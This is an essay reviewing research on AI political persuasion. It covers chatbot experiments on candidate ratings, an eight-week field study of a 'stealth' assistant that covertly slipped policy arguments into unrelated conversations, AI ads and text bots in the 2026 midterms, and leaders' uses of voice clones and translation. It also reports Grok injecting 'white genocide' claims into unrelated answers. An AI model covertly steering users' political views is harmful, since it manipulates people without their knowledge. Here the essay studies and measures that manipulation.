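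The American effect was probably smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. Lin and colleagues also tested a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views on the measure, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended up 23 points apart from those who talked to one arguing against it. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, since the presidential one included people with strong views, but they suggest that results about obscure policies overstate what AI can do for a famous politician. A newcomer might gain more, since Reagan's television show seems to have helped him most with voters who didn't know him as a politician.

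The American chatbots also urged their candidate's supporters to vote and tried to persuade opponents to stay home. Supporters rated their likelihood of voting about 2.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. The attempts to discourage opponents had no detectable effect.

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect on preference remained. They calculated this by comparing each person's immediate shift with how far that person was from their starting point a month later. This method also counts someone who shifted for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's arguments, and stayed there, as evidence of persistence. When they compared the two groups again, about a quarter of the gap remained, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chatbots may have had a lasting effect on preference,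 but the experiment was too small to be sure.

It is also unclear how well the results would carry over to a leader's official chatbot, which voters are unlikely to consider neutral. According to the study's supplement, the researchers described the AI to the American participants as neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards, although Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) says participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

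### Policy and personality

In the American experiment, chatbots were more persuasive when they argued from policy than from personal qualities. The published estimates imply a gap between the rival chatbots of about 3.8 points when they discussed policy and 1.9 when they discussed personal qualities.

The evidence for this difference is weak, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 3.6 points. When Lin and colleagues left out 65 people who had failed an attention check, the difference shrank to 1.6 points and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The choice of subject also had no clear effect on how people said they would vote.

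The personality conversations did not test charisma alone either. Participants could choose from 19 qualities, including experience and competence as well as charisma and courage, and the analysis pools them all. One pro-Trump message described him waving off his bodyguards and raising his fist after an attacker had wounded him. The followers Weber describes might well take that as proof of heroism. Another message praised Harris's openness without giving an example. Vargiu and Nai, who reviewed the study for *Nature* before writing about it, called this part of the design "intriguing but underdeveloped" in the published reviews, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

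### Persuasion without facts

In the American data, chatbots that told stories or tried to provoke anger were less persuasive than those that offered evidence, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary by the think tank AEI. This is only a correlation, and the researchers had told all of these chatbots to be respectful and fact-based. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues tested this directly by telling some chatbots, chosen at random, to avoid facts and reasoning and rely on analogies, metaphors and a powerful narrative.

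When the chatbots argued without facts, the gap between the rival chatbots' effects fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. One Canadian chatbot compared Carney to a seasoned captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. The Polish chatbot for Nawrocki had no detectable effect overall, and his own supporters became 3.3 points less favourable to him. Some of that drop may be because people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down than up.

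These results agree with research on policies, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans largely because it supplied more information. They also make it unlikely that a chatbot can build much support from imagery alone, at least in writing. But chatbots with the standard instructions used metaphors too, so the experiment shows the effect of removing facts and doesn't test whether a charismatic style makes facts more persuasive.

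In Poland, Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots not to adapt to the voter's concerns, questions or background. This reduced the gap by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance, although the true reduction could be as large as six points. Adapting to the voter therefore seems to matter less than using facts when a chatbot tries to change how people rate a candidate.

### Accuracy by side

The chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries. On a 0-to-100 accuracy scale, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's. With the standard instructions, the difference was about 2 points in Canada and 6 in Poland. Twelve other models showed the same pattern when Lin and colleagues asked them to write an opening message for Harris or Trump.

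Another AI system rated the accuracy. To check it for bias, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its ratings to 801 Democrats and Republicans, who on average agreed with every one. The scores mean less for claims about character, however. The message about Harris's openness and one about Trump's integrity both scored zero, partly because the AI judged them subjective or biased. A leader who mostly wants to seem brave or honest may not need to make many claims that can be checked.

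### What charisma researchers measure

Antonakis treats charisma as a way of signalling, through values, symbols and emotion, that a person is worth following. Nine of his twelve charismatic tactics are verbal: using metaphors, stories, contrasts, rhetorical questions and lists of three, expressing moral conviction, voicing the group's feelings, setting high goals, and showing confidence that the group can reach them. The other three are an animated voice, facial expressions and gestures.

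Because people can learn these tactics, researchers can test them in experiments. In 2011 Antonakis, Marika Fenley and Sue Liechti trained managers to use the tactics, and coworkers then rated those managers as more charismatic. In a later field experiment, Antonakis and other colleagues played a motivational speech to temporary workers who were preparing letters for a fundraising campaign. Workers who heard a version full of charismatic tactics produced about 17% more than those who heard a standard version. This is better evidence than a rating because the speech changed how much the listeners did. But they were being paid for the work, and the experiment didn't test whether they would follow the speaker outside that job.

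The Churchill-style speech that Antonakis scored for Zadeh shows that AI can use the verbal tactics in writing. The fact-free chatbots in Canada and Poland came closer to testing these tactics on voters, since they relied on metaphor and narrative, but they talked about a politician rather than speaking as one.

### A friend on the screen

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in a 1956 article on radio and television. They noticed that hosts and announcers spoke to the camera or microphone as if to one person, and that audiences came to feel they knew these performers as friends. Their examples included *Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which a woman spoke to each listener as though he were her sweetheart. The performer controlled the relationship, and the audience could only accept it or switch off.

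Researchers now usually measure such relationships with questionnaires, asking viewers, for instance, whether they would miss a presenter who went on holiday or whether the presenter seems like an old friend. A high score does not mean that viewers would vote for the presenter, so Kim and Patterson had to look separately for a link between watching *The Apprentice* and voting for Trump.

A chatbot that spoke as a politician would change the relationship Horton and Wohl described, because it could answer voters. It could ask about a voter's sick mother and remember the reply. The relationship with the politician would still be one-sided, however, because the politician would never know the conversation had taken place. Akbulut and colleagues found that people felt closer to an AI the more often they used it, but those people were getting to know the AI itself. That closeness might not extend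 to a politician whose name and face the AI used. Followers might also resent the chatbot if they thought their leader couldn't be bothered to talk to them.

### Voices and impersonations

Most of this research uses typed messages, although a charismatic speaker's voice is surely part of the appeal. An experiment published in *PNAS* in 2026 used AI callers to discuss politics by phone with about 4,300 American adults. Whether the caller sounded male or female made no meaningful difference to how persuasive it was (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). This result does not rule out an effect of warmth, confidence or a famous speaker's familiar delivery.

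In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 British adults. A control group recorded its own opinions about feminism, while the other participants had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Some spoke to a version that held that feminism had gone too far, some to one that held that it had not gone far enough, and the rest to one with no assigned position. Both versions with an assigned position moved people towards that position, and the pro-feminist one moved them further. Even the version without a position moved people in a pro-feminist direction.

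Frantzi and colleagues then examined the transcripts, separating what the AI argued from how it treated the listener. The AI flattered people or avoided challenging them in nearly all conversations. This affected how people felt about the conversation but was not linked to whether they changed their minds. If that holds more widely, an AI could make itself likeable without becoming more persuasive. However, the researchers did not assign this behavior at random, and they had few conversations without it for comparison. They also had no group that read the same arguments as text, so the study can't show what the voice contributed.

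Other researchers have tested imitations of real politicians. In 2021 Tom Dobber and colleagues reported an experiment with 278 people in the Netherlands, some of whom saw a fake video of a Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion. Those who saw it thought worse of him, but not of his party. So a fake video can change opinions of a politician without changing opinions of his party, though this one hurt him rather than helped him.

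In a British study from 2024, Steffen Herbold and colleagues had an LLM answer questions from a televised political debate in the style of the people who took part. Members of the public judged its answers to be more authentic and relevant than the real ones. This suggests an AI can pass for a politician in short written answers. A political chatbot probably has to seem authentic to build a following, but the study did not test whether people became attached to the person being imitated.

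### A better rating is not devotion

Lin and colleagues showed that AI can improve how people rate a candidate and change how they say they will vote. Their scale can't show whether anyone became more devoted. As Vargiu and Nai noted in their review, it makes people rate one candidate against the other, so a score of 50 could mean that someone likes both or neither. A Harris supporter who moves from 10 to 14 may like Trump a little more or Harris a little less. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle favours the first reading, saying that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate, not how they feel about their own.

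If that is right, the chatbots mostly reduced hostility among people on the other side. That could win an election, but charismatic authority depends on the leader's own followers. Many of those followers were already close to the end of the scale, which left little room to measure any increase in their enthusiasm.

A personal following would presumably also raise opinions of the leader more than opinions of the party. The American experiment found a change in preferences between the candidates but no change in feelings towards Democrats and Republicans. However, the effect on the candidates was small, and the experiment could easily have missed a one-point change in feelings towards the parties. In Canada, where the effect on candidates was larger, people who talked to a chatbot promoting a candidate also felt 2 to 4 points warmer towards that candidate's party. Canadians vote for a local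 member of Parliament, so a chatbot that praises Carney may help the Liberals nearly as much as him.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour, including on people's willingness to sign petitions. But someone who signs a petition supports its demand, and may not stay loyal to the politician who promoted it. A devoted follower stays with the leader and drops the demand if the leader does. Gladstone's caucus showed this kind of loyalty when it accepted home rule because he backed it.

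The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested something similar in a 2019 study. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so they could truthfully tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. On average, Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Changing their views to match his is much closer to what Weber meant by authority than rating him more highly. However, the shift may still reflect loyalty to the party he led, and the study didn't involve AI.

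Experiments have shown that AI can win support for a person in the weaker sense of a better rating or an intended vote. None of the experiments described here measured personal devotion, so they don't show whether AI can create it.

### An experiment on devotion

A good test would combine Barber and Pope's method with chatbots that speak as a politician. It might work like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who know little about a politician, perhaps a minor candidate in a party leadership contest who agrees to take part.
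2. They randomly assign each person to a chatbot that speaks in the politician's voice, a chatbot that speaks for the party, or a neutral chatbot. The first two give the same facts and arguments, and half of the people in each of these groups get a version that uses Antonakis's tactics.
3. The conversations continue for weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shows that researchers can run an experiment for that long.
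4. The politician then publicly reverses a position, and the party does not. The researchers record who follows the politician, who gives time or money, and who would still support the politician against the party.
5. They repeat the measurements several months after the last conversation.

Suppose 45% of those who talked to the politician's chatbot accept the reversal, compared with 30% of those who heard the same case from the party's chatbot. The facts alone wouldn't explain the 15-point difference, which would be loyalty to the person. If the two groups reacted alike, the politician's chatbot would have been little more than a good source of information.

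People usually become followers together, and even this experiment would not reproduce that. They see a crowd cheering and hear friends praise the leader, and a private conversation with a chatbot provides neither. Researchers could let some participants meet one another to test whether that matters. They would also have to decide whether it is ethical to try to make people devoted to a real politician, since telling them the truth afterwards might not undo that devotion. An invented politician would avoid that problem, but participants may find it hard to become devoted to someone nobody else has heard of.

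## Do the effects survive outside experiments?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, paid participants discussed politics with a chatbot. Outside experiments, a campaign can't count on voters to talk to its chatbot about politics, and a company that wanted to influence its users couldn't count on them to bring the subject up. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment in the summer of 2026. The American midterm elections that November provide some rougher evidence.

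### A chatbot that argued in passing

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla examined what a less obvious attempt could achieve. They compared stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot slips a position into conversations about other things, with overt persuasion, a conversation devoted to arguing for it.

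1. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, 4,423 people in all.
2. For four weeks, participants used an AI assistant that the researchers had built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude. They earned money for tasks such as planning a trip, which gave them time to get used to the assistant.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. The stealth group had 1,422 people. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant throughout, and 632 kept it until the last step.
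4. For eight weeks, the stealth group's assistant argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Its instructions told it to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. People in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.
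5. At the end, participants answered three questions about UBI. The group of 632 then had one overt conversation about it, while the others chatted about autumn, and everyone answered the questions again.

The table compares each kind of persuasion with the ordinary assistant. The third row treats one question, about a $1,500 monthly payment, as if it were a ballot.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
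|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on the imagined ballot, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect is so small that the experiment could barely distinguish it from zero. On the imagined ballot, the experiment could not rule out zero, since the plausible range runs from a 1.6-point shift away from the intended side to a 3.7-point shift toward it.

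### Why the stealth effect was so small

Many people never received the message. After five weeks, UBI had come up in conversation for only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the stealth group had still not encountered UBI by the end. Velez and colleagues had chosen UBI because it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money, yet the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Abortion, immigration and the war in Iran each came up in fewer than 1% of conversations on the platform.

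Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. As with the persuasion rate, dividing by exposure gives the effect on those who got the message:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

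Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is a weak argument. The sentences that named UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an overt one. This fits earlier evidence that chatbots persuade largely by supplying information. A pilot test also suggests that the subtle instructions were not the main problem. In the third week, the researchers gave some people's assistants similar instructions to speak well of social media, and paid participants to discuss that subject. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that remained three weeks later.

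Timing also makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because the researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while a stealth remark could be weeks old. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who got the message was 0.14 SD, or about two-fifths of the overt effect. That comparison is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was included. There was no later follow-up, but if 40% of the overt effect lasted for a month, as in the study of GPT-4o, it would be about 0.14 SD, still four times the stealth effect.

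People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all between 0.11 and 0.13 SD. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost of manipulation, but it may be small, since the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and did not use it detectably less during the eight weeks.

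### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment covered one policy that few Americans have firm views on, which should have made persuasion easier. Participants also had a financial reason to keep talking, which most people who are bored with an assistant lack. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects in a heated election. But a company willing to take more risks could raise politics more often, or train its model to persuade instead of just giving it instructions. It would also have years, rather than four weeks, to win its users' trust.

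The experiment featured no politicians, so it can't show whether stealth persuasion builds support for a leader. A leader's name could come up in conversations about almost anything in the news, which would give the assistant more chances to persuade. But opinions of a famous politician are harder to move, and people would probably notice sooner if their assistant kept praising one.

A leader could also openly offer an official chatbot. Its users would have chosen to talk about politics, as in the overt condition, but most of them would presumably already be supporters. The chatbot might win few new votes but still strengthen its users' loyalty to the leader. The field experiment provides no evidence about this possibility.

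### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, counted ads made or altered with AI. By May 2026 it had found 33, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September the count had reached 164, with just under $80 million spent (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported 220 ads by mid-October. A week after the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that spending was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle. This implies that the 2024 total was at most about $62,000, so almost any spending in 2026 would have looked like a huge increase.

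The Wesleyan Media Project found these advertisements using news reports, on-screen disclaimers and its staff's judgement. It regards its figures as an undercount, because viewers often can't tell that an advertisement involved AI and no federal rule requires a label. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

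In the September count, Republican candidates and their supporting groups accounted for 80% of the advertisements and 83% of the money, compared with 11% and 14% for the Democratic side. By November, according to Deck, Republican-affiliated groups had sponsored 90% of the advertisements. These figures divide sponsors by party, so they don't show how much of the money promoted individual leaders.

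The totals are also estimates of what sponsors spent on the advertisements, on television and online, not of spending on AI persuasion. A video made with AI reaches viewers in the same way as any other and, unlike a chatbot, can't answer an objection. AI mainly makes such videos cheaper to produce, and it lets campaigns show scenes that never happened.

Using AI may put voters off. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2026, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, only 10% of Americans said AI had a positive effect on society. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that distrust of AI is the one thing left and right seem to agree on. She thought the Texas Republican Ken Paxton had taken an unnecessary risk with an AI advertisement and would probably have done better to rely on the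 quotations in it alone. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out in the same article that an advertisement can still affect people emotionally when they know it is synthetic. The effect on votes would depend on which reaction was stronger.

### Text messages from a bot

AI text-message campaigns are closer to the experiments, because voters can reply and the bot can argue back. Before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used software from the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The messages introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record. More than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*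 (2026). Taylor won easily, so the bot is very unlikely to have decided the result.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, also used AI texting, although he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. He said he wanted voters to feel that the campaign listened to them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites the CBS report on one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

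People who sell the technology give higher figures. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* relies mainly on Marty Santalucia, a partner in the texting firm Vector Political, for how voters respond. The article puts the reply rate at 5% to 10%, and reports that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. But Santalucia also says that his firm's 2.5 million messages led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. Both claims could be true if the firm texted many people several times or doesn't count a single reply as a conversation.

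A reply may not lead to a persuasive conversation. Some people may write back only to complain, and others may already support the candidate. If only a fifth of those who reply talk for any length of time, a campaign with a 1.7% reply rate has a conversation that long with about one in 300 of the people it texts.

These bots may still be useful to campaigns because they record what voters say they care about, which campaigns can use in later messages. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that AI texting might help with turnout, but she doubts that AI can rescue a channel people already hate.

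### What the polling errors can show

Tadepalli thinks the election results are evidence that AI persuasion did little. He reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, voters should have swung late towards the side that sent them, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans had paid for most of the AI advertisements, so they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

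National polls missed in the same direction. According to Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, they had Democrats ahead by about nine points in the final three weeks, while the party was on course to win the national House vote by about 14. Morris, who runs polls himself, thinks most of the error arose because pollsters reached a politically representative group of people but misjudged which of them would vote. If so, we can infer little from the error about whether AI or anything else changed anyone's mind.

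Polling errors also can't reveal persuasion that the polls already captured. Republicans were already running AI advertisements in May. If these won over some voters by the summer, those voters would have told pollsters in the autumn, and the polls would have been correct. Persuasion could cause a polling error only if it happened after the last polls or if people hid their change of mind from pollsters.

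A more basic problem with the vote totals is that nobody knows what they would have been without AI. Suppose AI advertisements moved one voter in a hundred from the Democrats to the Republicans. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the Democrats' 14-point lead would have been 16 points without the advertisements. The published result would still be 14 points if the advertisements had done nothing.

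Tadepalli's comparison is evidence against very large effects. If AI advertising gave a decisive advantage to whoever bought the most, the party that bought nearly all of it would probably not have lost so badly. He also reports that campaigns admitted the advertisements weren't very effective. Their admission is more direct evidence than the polls, although campaigns can't easily measure the effect of their own advertisements.

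Votes are secret, so researchers can't measure the effect of a text campaign by looking up how each recipient voted. They could randomly choose which neighbourhoods receive the messages and compare the official results. With a reply rate near 1%, though, the effect would probably be too small to detect without very many neighbourhoods. Researchers could instead survey recipients and a control group afterwards, but many people who ignore political texts also ignore surveys.

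Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This suggests that good writing is not enough to attract an audience. But the report includes only operations that OpenAI caught, and the models available then were much less persuasive than those of 2026.

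### The problem of attention

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can change people's minds in experiments. But he calls persuasiveness the easy part. Someone who wants to persuade the public must first get people's attention, and he thinks this will limit what AI can do for the foreseeable future.

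The costs he cites support this view. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, but getting people's attention is still expensive, so the total is only a quarter to a half lower. Savings of that size would help any campaign, but they wouldn't let a poorly funded campaign outspend a rich opponent.

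However, people increasingly go to chatbots by choice. A voter who asks a chatbot about the candidates is already giving it their attention, so reaching that voter costs almost nothing. Velez and colleagues accept that this trend may increase opportunities for persuasion.

So far, conversations about elections are a small share of the total. In the last week of September 2026, elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of conversations with Claude in the United States, and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues in general accounted for about 5.75%. Velez and colleagues cite these figures from an analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

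The share of people who have such conversations could be much larger than the share of conversations, because a regular user has many conversations. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 1,501 of the 202,521 conversations over the eight weeks were about the midterms. That is 0.74% of conversations, but nearly one for every two participants. A few enthusiasts may have had most of them, and the participants were more politically engaged than the average voter.

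How much chatbots sway voters depends as much on who asks them about politics as on how many people do. Velez and colleagues expect that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade. That seems right for someone who wants to discuss tax policy. But a person who asks a chatbot whom to vote for has probably not decided, and may be easier to influence than almost anyone a campaign could text.

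Politicians wouldn't automatically gain this new reach. A campaign controls what its own bot writes, but to influence the assistants that people consult every day, a leader would need the help of the AI companies that control them, or a way to influence the sources the assistants read. Velez and colleagues think influencing the sources might have larger effects than the ones they measured, but they didn't test it.

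### How many votes would a text campaign win?

A rough calculation shows how much each of these factors matters. It multiplies four numbers:

votes gained = people texted × share who reply × share of repliers who change their vote × share of the effect that lasts

| Step | Figure | People left | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Assumed, though close to the number in Wisconsin |
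| Share who reply | 1.7% | 17,000 | Measured by one campaign in 2026 |
| Share of repliers who change their vote | 4% | 680 | Assumed, on the basis of experiments with paid participants |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 14% | 95 | Borrowed from experiments on policies, five to ten months later |

The 4% is about half the average gap in voting intentions between people who talked to rival candidates' chatbots in Canada and Poland, since each chatbot produced only part of that gap. The American figures would give less than 2%. The estimate of 680 also assumes that everyone who replies has a conversation as long as those in the experiments. If only a fifth of them do, the estimate falls to 136.

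A campaign that texted a million people in the spring might gain about 95 votes in November. If it waited until the last few days, it might gain nearly 680. Either number could decide a very close local race, but in an election with a million voters, 680 votes is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Repetition could raise the total. Suppose people who reply have a conversation every month, each one shifts the vote by four points, and 40% of whatever has built up remains a month later, roughly as in the study of GPT-4o. Just after the latest of many conversations, the effect would be:

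4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 6.7 points

These assumptions are generous, because the same arguments probably lose force with repetition and some people would stop replying. The next table compares the gains from repetition with those from wider reach, assuming in each case that the last conversation takes place just before the vote.

| Scenario, for one million voters | Calculation | Votes gained |
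|---|---|---|
| 1.7% reply once | 17,000 × 4% | 680 |
| 1.7% talk to the bot every month | 17,000 × 6.7% | about 1,130 |
| 10% reply once, the top of the range NPR gives | 100,000 × 4% | 4,000 |
| Half discuss the election once with an assistant that favours the candidate | 500,000 × 4% | 20,000 |
| Half do so every month | 500,000 × 6.7% | about 33,300 |

Monthly repetition raises the total by about two-thirds, while increasing reach from a 1.7% reply rate to half of all voters raises it nearly thirtyfold. Only the scenarios with very wide reach could change the result of an ordinary election. In those scenarios, an assistant that people already use would have to argue openly for one candidate without driving its users away.

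Covert persuasion would be less likely to drive users away. In the field experiment, it shifted the hypothetical vote on basic income by one percentage point, averaged over all participants, including those who never encountered the argument. If the effect were the same in a real election, an assistant with a million regular users could move 10,000 votes. The plausible range runs from 16,000 votes lost to 37,000 gained, and opinions of a well-known politician would be harder to change than opinions on basic income. Still, a company could attempt this with a single change to its chatbot's instructions. At the rate the text campaign achieved in its last days, a campaign would have to text nearly 15 million people to gain 10,000 votes.

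## How have individual leaders used AI so far?

Few well-known leaders have used AI to argue with voters one at a time, as the text-message bots do. Most have used it to imitate themselves or to make pictures and videos. Some use it to reach people in places where they can't appear or can't speak the language. Some use it to glorify themselves, attack their rivals, or both.

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan who make political content or try to counter manipulation. They found a great deal of AI-generated flattery, much of it obviously artificial, and few deceptive attacks. Before the 2024 elections in both places, many people had expected such attacks to be politicians' main use of AI. One Indian consultant said his team made a candidate's picture cartoonish on purpose, because people who understood the message did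 not care whether the image was real. The interviews show what the interviewees believe about persuasion, but do not measure its effect on votes.

| Leader | What the tool did | Who ran it | Known reach | Sign of a change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imran Khan, Pakistan | Delivered a speech in his voice while he was in prison | His party's staff | 4.5 million views | None in polls |
| Narendra Modi, India | Translated his Hindi speeches into eight languages | His party, with a government system | Unknown | No net gain of seats in the south |
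| Prabowo Subianto, Indonesia | Drew him as a cute cartoon | A professional campaign team | Large, but nobody has counted it separately | He won, but many other things had changed |
| Donald Trump, United States | Made images and videos of him and his opponents | Trump and his staff | 12.6 million followers on Truth Social | Approval fell, for many possible reasons |
| Takahiro Anno, Japan | Answered questions about his manifesto | Anno's own campaign | Unknown | Over 150,000 votes for a newcomer |

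### Imran Khan's voice from prison

Khan, a former cricket captain, was prime minister of Pakistan until parliament removed him in April 2022. Censors banned him from radio and television in 2023, and the authorities barred his party, PTI, from holding rallies, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023). He went to prison in August 2023.

In December 2023, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister Imran Khan sent notes out through his lawyers. Party staff expanded them into a speech in his style, and ElevenLabs software read it in a copy of his voice. The four-minute message closed a five-hour online rally, and captions identified the voice as AI. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) reports more than 4.5 million views, despite seven hours of restrictions on social media. One listener in Lahore found the voice unconvincing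 and the grammar strange.

Even if every view came from a different voter, the rally would have reached only 3.5% of Pakistan's 129 million registered voters. People who watch a party's five-hour broadcast are also likely to support that party already.

Gallup Pakistan (2024) found that 60% of Pakistanis had a favourable opinion of Khan in June 2023, and 57% did in a survey that ran from two days before the online rally until 5 January. That difference is close to the margin of error, so there is no sign that the clone made him more popular. But the survey couldn't have detected a small effect. If one in ten of the 4.5 million viewers had come to like him, his national rating would have risen by about a third of a point. The clone may also have slowed a decline, since his main rival, Nawaz Sharif, rose from 36% to 52% over the same period.

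In the February 2024 election, PTI's candidates had to stand as independents but still won more seats than any party. Iqtidar's *Key trends revealed by the Pakistan elections* (2024) puts their total at 101 of 265 seats, too few to form a government. Fortune (2024) linked the result to Khan's lasting popularity and to high inflation. PTI then released an AI video in which Khan claimed victory. He was still in prison in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The many cases against Pakistan ex-PM Imran Khan* (2026).

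The clone also gave Khan's staff some power over what he appeared to say, because they wrote the final text and he couldn't correct it in public. Other people can imitate him too, and a leader who can't appear in person will find it hard to disown a forgery. The Express Tribune's *Viral visuals of Imran Khan meeting his lawyers in Adiala jail* (2026) reports that AI-made images falsely showing him meeting his lawyers in prison went viral in November 2026.

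### Modi's translated speeches

Modi usually speaks Hindi, which many people in southern and eastern India don't understand. In December 2023 he asked an audience in Varanasi to put on earphones and listen to him in Tamil. Bhashini, a public platform supported by the Indian government, provided the translation. His party, the BJP, later translated his speeches into eight languages, four of them southern, according to NDTV's *How BJP Is Using AI In Campaign For Lok Sabha Polls*. Tech Policy Press reports that the delay in live translation fell from six seconds to one. A party spokesman claimed the translation was 90% accurate, but Bhashini had done no audit to support that.

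According to Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*, the BJP wanted to make Modi's personality accessible as well as his policies. Any interpreter could have conveyed the policies, but Deccan Herald wrote that audiences could now hear his trademark pauses and catchphrases in their own language. A leader who can do this depends a little less on regional politicians to speak to those voters for him.

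The same newspaper wrote that Modi's popularity in the south was growing "thanks to AI", but it gave no measurements. The BJP won 29 southern seats in both 2019 and 2024, while its national total fell from 303 to 240. It gained seats in some southern states and lost them in Karnataka. Seats are a crude measure, and the party might have done worse without the translations, but this is hardly evidence of a large effect. Modi was also already famous and had been prime minister for ten years. DGAP, a German think tank, notes that he was already appearing at distant rallies as a 3-D hologram in 2014.

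AI imitations of a leader can serve a party as well as the leader. In Tamil Nadu, AI versions of M. Karunanidhi and J. Jayalalithaa appeared during the 2024 campaign, years after both politicians had died (New Lines Magazine describes several such cases). The living politicians who used their images could gain power from them.

### Prabowo's cartoon

Prabowo is a former special forces commander whom critics accuse of human rights abuses. He lost the presidential elections of 2014 and 2019 to Joko Widodo. In the 2024 election, his campaign presented him, at 72, as *gemoy*, Indonesian slang for cute. A chubby-cheeked cartoon of him, made with the image generator Midjourney, appeared on billboards, stickers and sweatshirts. He won in the first round with about 59% of the vote.

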